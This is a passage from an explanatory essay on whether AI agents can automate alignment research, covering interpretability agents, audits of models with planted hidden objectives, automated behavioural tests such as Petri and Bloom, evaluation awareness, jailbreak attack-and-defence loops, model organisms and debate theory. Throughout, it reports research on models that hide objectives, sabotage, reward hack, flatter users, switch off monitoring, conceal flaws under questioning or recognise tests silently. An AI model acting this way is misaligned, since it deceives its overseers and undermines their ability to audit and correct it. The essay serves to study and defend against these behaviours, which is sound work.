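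Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE for this second job. HyVE observes a component, proposes what it does, and writes and runs code that intervenes on the component to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again. The team tested HyVE on 84 small networks that do tasks such as counting and sorting. Researchers had built these networks from short programs, so the correct explanation of each component was known.

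The best version of HyVE chose the right role from five options for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The version that was best at describing whole tasks got 83% of them right. Detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The circuits were also easy, averaging about two components each. On a harder circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, a version of HyVE running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten components.

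The stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations. They failed more often at testing those explanations, because the tests were incomplete, the code crashed or the results were inconclusive. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better coding models should fix the crashes, but misunderstanding the results may be harder to fix. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents using SAEs could design comparisons to rule out false leads but frequently misinterpreted the measurements.

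Other systems combine more of the steps. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) links an agent that finds features to another that explains them. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses and tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, though people still define its research objective.

### When the answer key is wrong

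Khan and colleagues could score HyVE because they knew how the small networks worked. For ordinary models, the obvious alternative is to check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published circuits and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent's conclusions matched the human experts' quite well. But it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. Designing its own experiments, which took about 14 tool calls per component, brought no consistent benefit.

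Haklay and colleagues then found that Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, including which components did what, though it had not mentioned this during the analysis. To test whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, they mixed in increasing amounts of noise. Its performance fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its success. With less noise it did nearly as well as before, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern.

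The human explanations weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head, a component that moves information between words, as attending to the previous word. Across 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score an agent's groups of similar attention heads without comparing them to a human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so swaps within a group should change the output less than swaps between groups. The score can range from −1 to 1. On five circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Agents could optimise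 this score on circuits that nobody has studied. But it tests only whether the heads belong together, so an agent could group heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

### Models that describe activations

Researchers can also train a model to read activations directly, instead of having agents use the existing tools. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, with some extra training in answering questions about that model's activations. A researcher can give it activations and ask, for example, whether the model thinks it is being tested.

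Oracles can miss things or make them up. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which an oracle fails to report a particular concept. A question can also lead an oracle to give a plausible answer that isn't based on the activation. Developers can only train an oracle on questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation *h* into a short English description. The other sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards both copies for a close match, which the researchers measure as

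$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect match. The NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

NLAs have already been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had decided that the user's first language was Russian. This gave the researchers a lead, but they worked out the cause themselves. They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

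NLAs also invent details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to general themes, especially ones that recur across neighbouring words, and check important findings by other methods. In one check, they studied Opus 4.6 as it prepared to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description to be about a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added these to the model's own activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

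Šekrst and Geld object that a close match shows only that the description identifies the activation. "The book with the torn red cover" may be enough for a librarian to find the right book, but it doesn't say what the book is about. A description can score well without being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this. Some of their early runs produced garbled text even as the score rose, which they prevented by first training the NLA on summaries written by Claude.

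The objection matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs, 2026) reports that NLAs indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely registered artificial formatting would behave the same way. The experiments show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it is still unclear whether this amounts to a belief that it is being tested.

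### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditing game tests several of these skills at once. Researchers train a model organism to have a hidden objective, and an auditor who doesn't know the objective tries to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the auditors were four teams of people, and three of them succeeded. Agents can now play the same game repeatedly, which lets researchers compare tools.

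The target model in Anthropic's game tries to please a reward model, the system that grades a model's answers during training. It learned from documents about an invented research paper that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and it exploits these preferences and hides that it does so. Earlier agents could discover this objective only by using the target's training data. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an NLA and no access to that data, succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Without NLAs, agents succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

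This is a real improvement, but the agent still failed in most runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the NLA on the layer where earlier research had found the relevant feature. When they used a later layer, the descriptions didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the target's pretraining documents, search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

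*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which did not look inside the model. That tool used another model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

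The interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target then often confessed to things it hadn't done, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

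Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the agent didn't use it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected. An SAE showed features related to the format of programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, though, agents detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and only 1 of 16 without. With two of the tools that generate many prompts, they detected it in 15 of 16.

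These results help explain two apparently conflicting claims about activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles match or exceed the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says they bring agents no clear gains in practice. A tool can be better than other ways of looking inside a model and still add little for an agent that can talk to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

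A person working with an agent has done well on an easier task. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

Showing that a model has no hidden objective is much harder than finding one that somebody planted, because the conclusion has to hold in every situation the model might meet. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations of a model's internal mechanisms come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An NLA reads only one layer and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on all of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. People have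 to choose where to look and decide how much finding nothing should reassure them.

### Will more compute be enough?

Optimists think that compute and better tools could eventually automate all of interpretability. They argue that each advance in understanding a model's internals makes the next tool easier to check, and that general methods such as NLAs might reduce the need for clever theories about how models work. Sceptics worry that agents will produce labels that score well but aren't faithful. They also expect people to keep inventing the important new methods, as Hobbhahn did when he distinguished improving an existing interpretability method from inventing a new one.

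Results from NLAs support parts of both views. Their matching scores rose steadily with more training, and their descriptions became more informative on five tests with known answers. An older tool also made the newer one easier to check, because researchers could compare the descriptions with SAE features, and the two mostly agreed. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. If more compute improves the score without making the descriptions more truthful, compute alone won't solve the faithfulness problem.

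People also invented the method. Kit Fraser-Taliente devised it during a research fellowship at Anthropic, two other researchers had proposed a similar design in 2023, and another arrived at a closely related one independently. Several people had the idea, which suggests it was a natural next step that an agent might also have found. The agents in the experiments above didn't have to invent a method, because people gave them one.

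A test of the whole programme would need models with hidden objectives and similar models without them, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as successes. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and Treutlein and colleagues had only two harmless models. The agents would receive the models but no training data and no hints about which layer to examine. They would have to find the relevant features and circuits, and predict how particular interventions would change a model's behaviour on new prompts before trying those interventions. Other agents would audit the same models through conversation alone, to show how much access to the models' internals helped.

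A different experiment could test whether agents can supply new concepts. Researchers could take an agent whose training data ended before NLAs were invented, give it only the older tools, and see whether it came up with something as useful. Claude remembered the published circuit, but the early cut-off would prevent this agent from remembering the answer. Even an agent that passed both tests might struggle with a flaw that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than flaws that emerge more diffusely.

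## Can agents build safety tests and deliberately misaligned models?

Sheshadri and colleagues designed the process for making the flawed models in AuditBench and checking that each one misbehaved. Language models wrote the training data, tried to get the flawed models to confess and graded the results. Much of the work on evaluations, robustness and model organisms similarly consists of writing text and code and running many trials, which agents do well. Deciding what to test for is harder to automate, as is judging whether an artificial test or flaw is enough like the real thing.

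### From an instruction to a judged transcript

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would switch off its own monitoring. To test this by hand, the researcher has to build a simulated workplace, write the messages, run the model and read the transcripts. Petri does most of this automatically. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in ordinary language. In one example, the model advises a hospital and finds a memo saying that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. It also has the means to disable their monitoring.
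2. An auditor agent fills in the details. It writes the user's messages, invents the tools and makes up whatever they return. If the model opens a file, the auditor writes the file's contents.
3. The auditor talks to the model for many turns. If the model refuses something, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model quotes the important passages, summarises the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
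5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instruction.

Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building an experiment by hand to find out how much models rely on their written reasoning. Rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes, although the researchers already knew what experiment they wanted. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other organisations will see the results as neutral.

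Petri is mainly for exploring what a model might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The researcher describes only the behaviour, and an agent invents the scenarios. Other agents act out the scenarios with the model, and a judge scores the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. It took a few days to design and generate tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, for 16 models.

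### Do the judges agree with people?

Automated tests save little time if people have to read every transcript to check the scores. When Anthropic released Petri, it reported that a model judging the same transcripts twice gave scores that typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. As a judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lets users choose a different model for each role, so a laboratory can use a competitor's model as the judge.

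Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom's judge models by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. These correlations probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the researchers had already refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes. The sample was also small. The results still suggest that a good judge model can rank transcripts in roughly the same order as a person would.

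For judgements with a few fixed categories, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) used a panel of model judges to decide whether models had been too permissive when told to pursue profit. On 100 responses, the panel agreed with each of two human annotators (kappa 0.71 and 0.81) more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.68), so replacing one of them with the panel would not have made the labels less consistent.

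Subtle cases are harder to judge. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 responses. They agreed least, both with each other and with model judges, on responses to prompts with a covert framing. Two model judges disagreed on 3.7% of responses overall and on 7.6% of responses to covert prompts. Alignment researchers care a great deal about covert misbehaviour, but they can't simply rely on human judgement for these cases, because people find them harder too.

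### What a score means

Even if a judge reads every transcript correctly, the resulting score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model deceives the user in half of the scenarios that give it a reason to. If 20 of a test's 100 scenarios give it a reason, the test reports a 10% deception rate. Adding 100 scenarios that give it no reason to deceive lowers the rate to 5%, though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios, and recommends using them to compare models.

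Even a comparison can be misleading if models respond to the story in which a test is set. Anthropic used Petri to study when models report wrongdoing by the organisation they work for. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when it was dumping clean water into the ocean and the documents said this was harmless. They did so less often than when the wrongdoing was real, so the facts did affect their behaviour. But a researcher who saw only the original scenario might conclude that a model was acting on moral principles, when it was partly playing a role in a familiar kind of story. People found this out by reading the transcripts, coming up with possible explanations and designing variations of the scenario to test them.

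Tests on models with known behaviours provide some evidence that Bloom's scores measure what they are meant to. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten different quirks and hid the instructions from the judge. The scores clearly separated the quirky models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the quirky one.

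But these models were following instructions, and the researchers had specified which quirk Bloom should look for. The result shows that Bloom can measure a known behaviour under test conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model will show that behaviour in real work. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that their benchmarks and Petri audits are only proxies for misalignment in deployment. Users soon notice when a coding benchmark is poor, but sabotage may be so rare in normal use that nobody notices for months that a safety test has wrongly passed a model.

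### Deciding what to test

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying scenarios that a person had written. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 seed instructions and reported that its researchers had spent most of their seed-writing time brainstorming behaviours and situations. They took ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

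AuditBench shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on their flawed models with 106 of its standard instructions, then gave an investigating agent the 50 most concerning transcripts for each model. With these, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 30.9% of runs, slightly fewer than through conversation alone. The effect varied by behaviour. Petri raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that deferred too much to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for models with a planted attitude to animal welfare. Many of the standard scenarios offer a dramatic opportunity for sabotage, so an investigator learns little from them about a model whose flaw has nothing to do with sabotage.

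Bloom invents the scenarios once a person has named the behaviour, but the results depend on which model invents them and runs the conversations. On one quirk, conversations run by Claude Opus 4.1 separated the quirky model from the ordinary one by about six points out of ten, while those run by GPT-5 with the same scenarios separated them by about one point. A low score can therefore mean either that the target is safe or that the auditor tested it poorly.

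Chen and colleagues suggest automating more of the choice of what to test for. They propose a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test, though somebody would still have to notice the failure. They also suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier models. This could help with failures that resemble past ones, but there have been few generations to learn from, and a forecaster might miss a danger that first appears in a much more capable model.

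### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. For example, the later version raised the possibility that a conversation was secretly an evaluation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for satisfying whatever grades it, so the model may be learning to reason about the grader.

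Petri's simulations contain many clues that they are tests. Its auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some scenarios contained messages dated 2024, though the model being tested had been trained on more recent text.

An agent can remove many such clues. In Petri 2.0, a separate model checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back implausible ones to be rewritten. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand. On Claude models, the automatic check reduced test awareness by a median of 37.2%, the manual revisions by 21.7% and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so with both methods, a model that had mentioned being tested in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 10%. The figures also count only cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test, and the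 NLA results suggest that models can recognize tests without writing anything about it.

Anthropic has also tried a stricter measure, in which a judge compares a simulated transcript with a real one and must pick which is real. The judge would pick a perfect simulation half the time. On scenarios about reward hacking, it picked Petri's simulation only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases raised this to 32.8%. An add-on called Dish applies the same idea by running the tests inside the software people use with the model.

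Sometimes a model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested. If it finds proof of a crime and happens to have unrestricted access to email, realistic file names will not make the situation seem ordinary. Anthropic's researchers tried making opportunities for drastic action less obvious by placing them later and surrounding them with routine material. Some models then scored lower for taking drastic action because they missed the opportunities altogether, which did not show that they had become safer.

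When an agent optimises a model's audit score, training could lower the score by making the model better at recognising audits. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that increased test awareness. But this check covers only measurable awareness, so more optimisation could still favour models that recognise a test and don't mention it.

### Attack and defence

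Robustness research has some of the best feedback in alignment. An attack on a model either gets it to do something forbidden or fails, and another model can usually tell which. Each attempt takes seconds, so an attacking agent can try thousands of variations, keep the ones that work and pass them to a defending agent as training data. The defender also needs to train on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is robust but useless. Both agents improve by trying many things and checking a score, much like an agent that speeds up training code. Claudini showed that attacking agents aren't limited to methods people have already found.

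Cheap attempts help attackers especially. If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand gets through is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

A developer can find weak points this way before anyone else does, but a defence that scores very well on an ordinary benchmark may still be easy for a persistent attacker to break.

Chen and colleagues' agents built jailbreak defences that combined further safety training with direct edits to the model's internal representation of refusal. Chen and colleagues deliberately scored these defences against three very different kinds of disguise. Their single-benchmark trials showed that defences developed against one kind don't carry over to others. A defending agent learns to stop the attacks it has seen, and may have no reason to learn what those attacks have in common.

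In a similar example from AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained flawed models to hide their flaws. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions, another model rewrote each confession into an innocent reply, and the flawed model trained on the rewritten version. This worked well against new attempts of the same general kind. But the training covered only conversations, and one auditing tool had the models continue plain text instead. Among the models that had learned their flaw from documents, an agent with this tool identified the flaw in more than 80% of runs, even after the more effective kind of secrecy training.

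The defence worked much better in models that had learned their flaw from example conversations, where the tool's advantage largely disappeared after the stronger training. The agent also didn't need a full confession, since any revealing text was enough. So this was an imperfect test of the defence, but it does show that a model can pass tests against one family of attacks and remain vulnerable to another.

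Attackers respond to each new defence, whereas a coding benchmark stays the same when a model gets better at it. Giving a fresh attacking agent a fixed budget to break each defence would therefore be more informative than rerunning a list of old attacks. This is easy to automate and gives a clear score. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search may only mean that the attacker lacked the right idea. Better agents and larger budgets can increase confidence in a defence, but people still have to decide how much searching is enough.

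### Making a model with a known flaw

To make a model organism, researchers choose a flaw, produce training data that will cause it, train the model and check that it has the flaw. Then they use the model to test a detection method or a remedy. Language models can already do most of the steps after the first, within a process that people have designed.

Much of the training data now consists of invented documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a detailed recipe. The researchers described a fictional world and broke the description into 11 key facts. For each fact, a language model listed 75 types of document in which it might appear. It then produced 40 ideas for each type and wrote between one and ten documents for each idea. The number of ideas is

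$$11\times 75\times 40=33{,}000$$

At an average of 5.5 documents per idea, this would give about 180,000 documents, more than anyone could write by hand for a single experiment. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the collection for one pass.

Developers can use cheaper models for the simpler steps. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 helped describe the fictional world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the types of document, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 56,000 documents. The documents described a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as useful for alignment. The researchers hoped that a model which believed this could learn to reward hack without becoming misaligned more broadly, but the planted belief didn't prevent the broader misalignment.

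Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each of their document-trained models. For the others, they had Claude write 3,000 conversations that showed the flaw, and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones so that the models would behave normally the rest of the time. With 14 flaws, two kinds of data and two kinds of secrecy training, they produced 56 models. For each flaw, a model then generated 50 scenarios to bring it out and scored the responses. All the trained models showed their flaw more strongly than the original model did. Other researchers can reuse this process, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did for four of the flaws.

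Confirming that a model has the intended flaw can require comparing its answers on similar cases, as well as counting how often the flaw appears. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained medical models to show demographic biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. They tested for these biases with pairs of cases that differed only in the relevant detail, such as the patient's sex. A model that diagnosed arthritis too readily in both men and women would have a flaw, but not the intended one. Agents can easily run this kind of comparison.

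Model organisms also help researchers find remedies that backfire. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when a prompt changes in unimportant respects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested it on models with planted flaws and found that it can make them more firmly misaligned. The study used planted flaws because it is often unclear whether a naturally occurring model is misaligned, and hard to isolate the cause.

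In Hobbhahn's terms, all this is closer to pipeline automation than research automation. An agent like the AARs could probably also run the whole cycle and adjust the training when a flaw failed to appear, since each step is a program or a piece of writing and the result is easy to score. Scoring the choice of flaw would be much harder. For example, an agent could generate a thousand models with odd preferences about recipes, but researchers would learn very little about scheming from them.

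### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural one?

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) made 61 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, and tested four interpretability techniques on them. The results depended strongly on the method used to train in the flaw, even among models that showed the flaw equally often. The techniques tended to find less when the flaw was mixed into a model's ordinary post-training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

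The training can also damage the model in other ways. Wang and colleagues examined 80 organisms that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. Because these models had learned to give one-word answers, some could no longer explain a decision. On average, they scored 86% as high as the original model for ordinary conversation and 47% as high for natural-looking reasoning. Retraining on the same rules with preference optimisation repaired much of the damage.

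This changed how well some of the tools appeared to work. The logit lens, which translates the activity in a model's middle layers into likely next words, usually improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. Researchers who tested it only on damaged models might have dismissed it too quickly. But narrow training can also leave clearer traces inside a model, which make other tools look better than they are. Because the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct for them by marking every result down.

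Wang and colleagues propose mixing the flawed model back towards the original. If *W*₀ stands for the original model's weights and *W*₁ for the flawed model's, the mixture is

$$W=(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_1$$

At *q* = 1 the model has the full flaw and all the damage, and at *q* = 0 it has neither. The aim is to find a value in between where the model still shows the flaw but is otherwise normal. An agent could search for this value and the best training method, because Wang and colleagues use a set of scores to measure whether the model is "otherwise normal". But these scores measure how closely the deliberately flawed model resembles a healthy one, and it might still be quite unlike a model that had picked up the same flaw by accident.

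Some organisms come closer to this by acquiring a flaw that their training data doesn't directly demonstrate. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained one of its models only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed, then tested whether it would also agree with users who were wrong. A commercial model could learn to flatter users in much the same way, although here the researchers chose the data with that flaw in mind.

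The best comparison would be with accidental flaws that developers later understood, such as an early Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Russian, apparently because of mistranslated training data. If developers kept the affected versions, they could give them to auditing agents alongside models with similar planted flaws and see whether the same tools worked on both. The collection would grow slowly, because agents can't produce accidents on demand, and it would contain only flaws that somebody had noticed.

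## Can agents do alignment theory?

Researchers can run experiments on a model organism once they have trained it, but alignment theorists often work on questions that no experiment can yet answer, such as how to supervise a system far more capable than its supervisors. Agents are much better suited to the formal part of this work than to the conceptual part.

In formal theory, researchers state definitions and prove theorems from them. For example, they might write down the rules of a debate between two AI systems and prove that an honest debater can always win. In conceptual theory, they decide what is worth defining and which threats are plausible enough to study. Corrigibility, for instance, is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, but theorists don't agree on a precise definition. Wehner's very low feedback score for alignment theory seems fair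 for conceptual questions like these, but not for proofs, which a computer can check line by line.

### AI mathematics by late 2026

The best evidence about formal work comes from mathematics, where AI systems improved very quickly in 2026. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell whether the answers were correct without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems that had been open for years. An AI system produced the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

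On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Later that month, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Much of the theory of debate is also theoretical computer science,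 so a model that can do this work could probably prove theorems about debate too.

It is not yet clear how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error in one undermined the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rest could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Outsiders can't calculate the model's success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

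Even with these reservations, the Lean-checked results are strong evidence that AI can prove hard theorems once someone has stated the problem precisely. There is less evidence that it can choose good problems. Some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

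A computer-checked proof can also prove something other than what its readers think it does. In September, about ten thousand of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they proved that solutions can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force.

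The written proof and the Lean proof don't match either. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares them and finds, for example, that the written argument relies on an earlier published result at a point where the Lean argument does not. According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a comparison of the two, thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution anyway.

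Mathematicians could tell which version of the Navier–Stokes problem the agents had solved, because the problem has a precise official statement. Corrigibility has no such statement, so if an agent proved a theorem about a slightly wrong version of it, the mistake would be much harder to notice.

### What a theorem about debate covers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains a good example of what formal theory can offer. Suppose that a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. Alice, an AI system, says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks at random one of the papers that she counted as supporting her. The chance that she misreported it is at least

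$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac{1}{4}$$

Bob doesn't need to know which papers she misreported. If the claim he picks is hard to judge, Alice divides it into smaller claims and Bob picks again. After *d* rounds, a person judges the small claim that is left. If Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false claim in each round, the person will catch a false original claim with probability at least *ρ*⁻ᵈ.

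With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a dishonest Alice in one run is only 1 in 64. Repeating the run 200 times independently would catch her about 96% of the time, while an honest Alice would win every run. This takes 200 human judgements, whereas checking every small claim would take 99³, or about 970,000. The rules also forbid Alice to base her argument on only 50 of the 99 papers, because one misreported paper would then reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50.

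The theorem assumes that the person judges the smallest claims correctly. It also shows only that honesty is a winning strategy, not that training will produce honest debaters. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly analysed the game and ignored the training.

They show with a small example how training can fail. Two debaters repeatedly argue the same question, which has two possible answers, and the first debater can support either answer with a good argument or a bad one. After the good argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the opponent replies, but after the bad one, the judge believes whatever the opponent says. The first debater starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only when it loses.

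A debater who gives the right answer with the good argument always wins, so honesty is a winning strategy here. But suppose the opponent always agrees with the first debater. The first debater has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case it wins every round and never learns the right answer.

The objective used in earlier work allows a seemingly absurd strategy in which the opponent always agrees with the first debater. It scores the opponent by how many rounds it loses in the worst case, which is when the first debater is always right. The opponent then loses every round whatever it does, so all strategies score the same. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only losses in rounds that the opponent could have won. With this change, the first debater makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

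They also prove that an unreliable judge does more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. If 1% of the feedback in a standard online learning problem is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1%. A learner trained through debate may never get that close, because in some problems each wrong verdict leads to several wrong answers, and the number grows with the difficulty of the problem.

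Even a perfectly accurate debate might have undesirable effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that most theorems about debate concern correct verdicts, and that honest debaters could still disclose information they shouldn't.

Lechner and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm some of the proof ideas and examples, but wrote and verified all the proofs themselves. A model like the one behind OpenAI's manuscripts might have found the proofs faster, but it is less obvious that the model would have decided to study debate as a learning problem.

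Lechner and colleagues defend that decision with a conceptual argument. Earlier theory assumed that AI would surpass people by doing harder computations, but they think it is more likely to do so by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned. The two views lead to different definitions and theorems, but no theorem can show which is right.

### A correct theorem about a fixed goal

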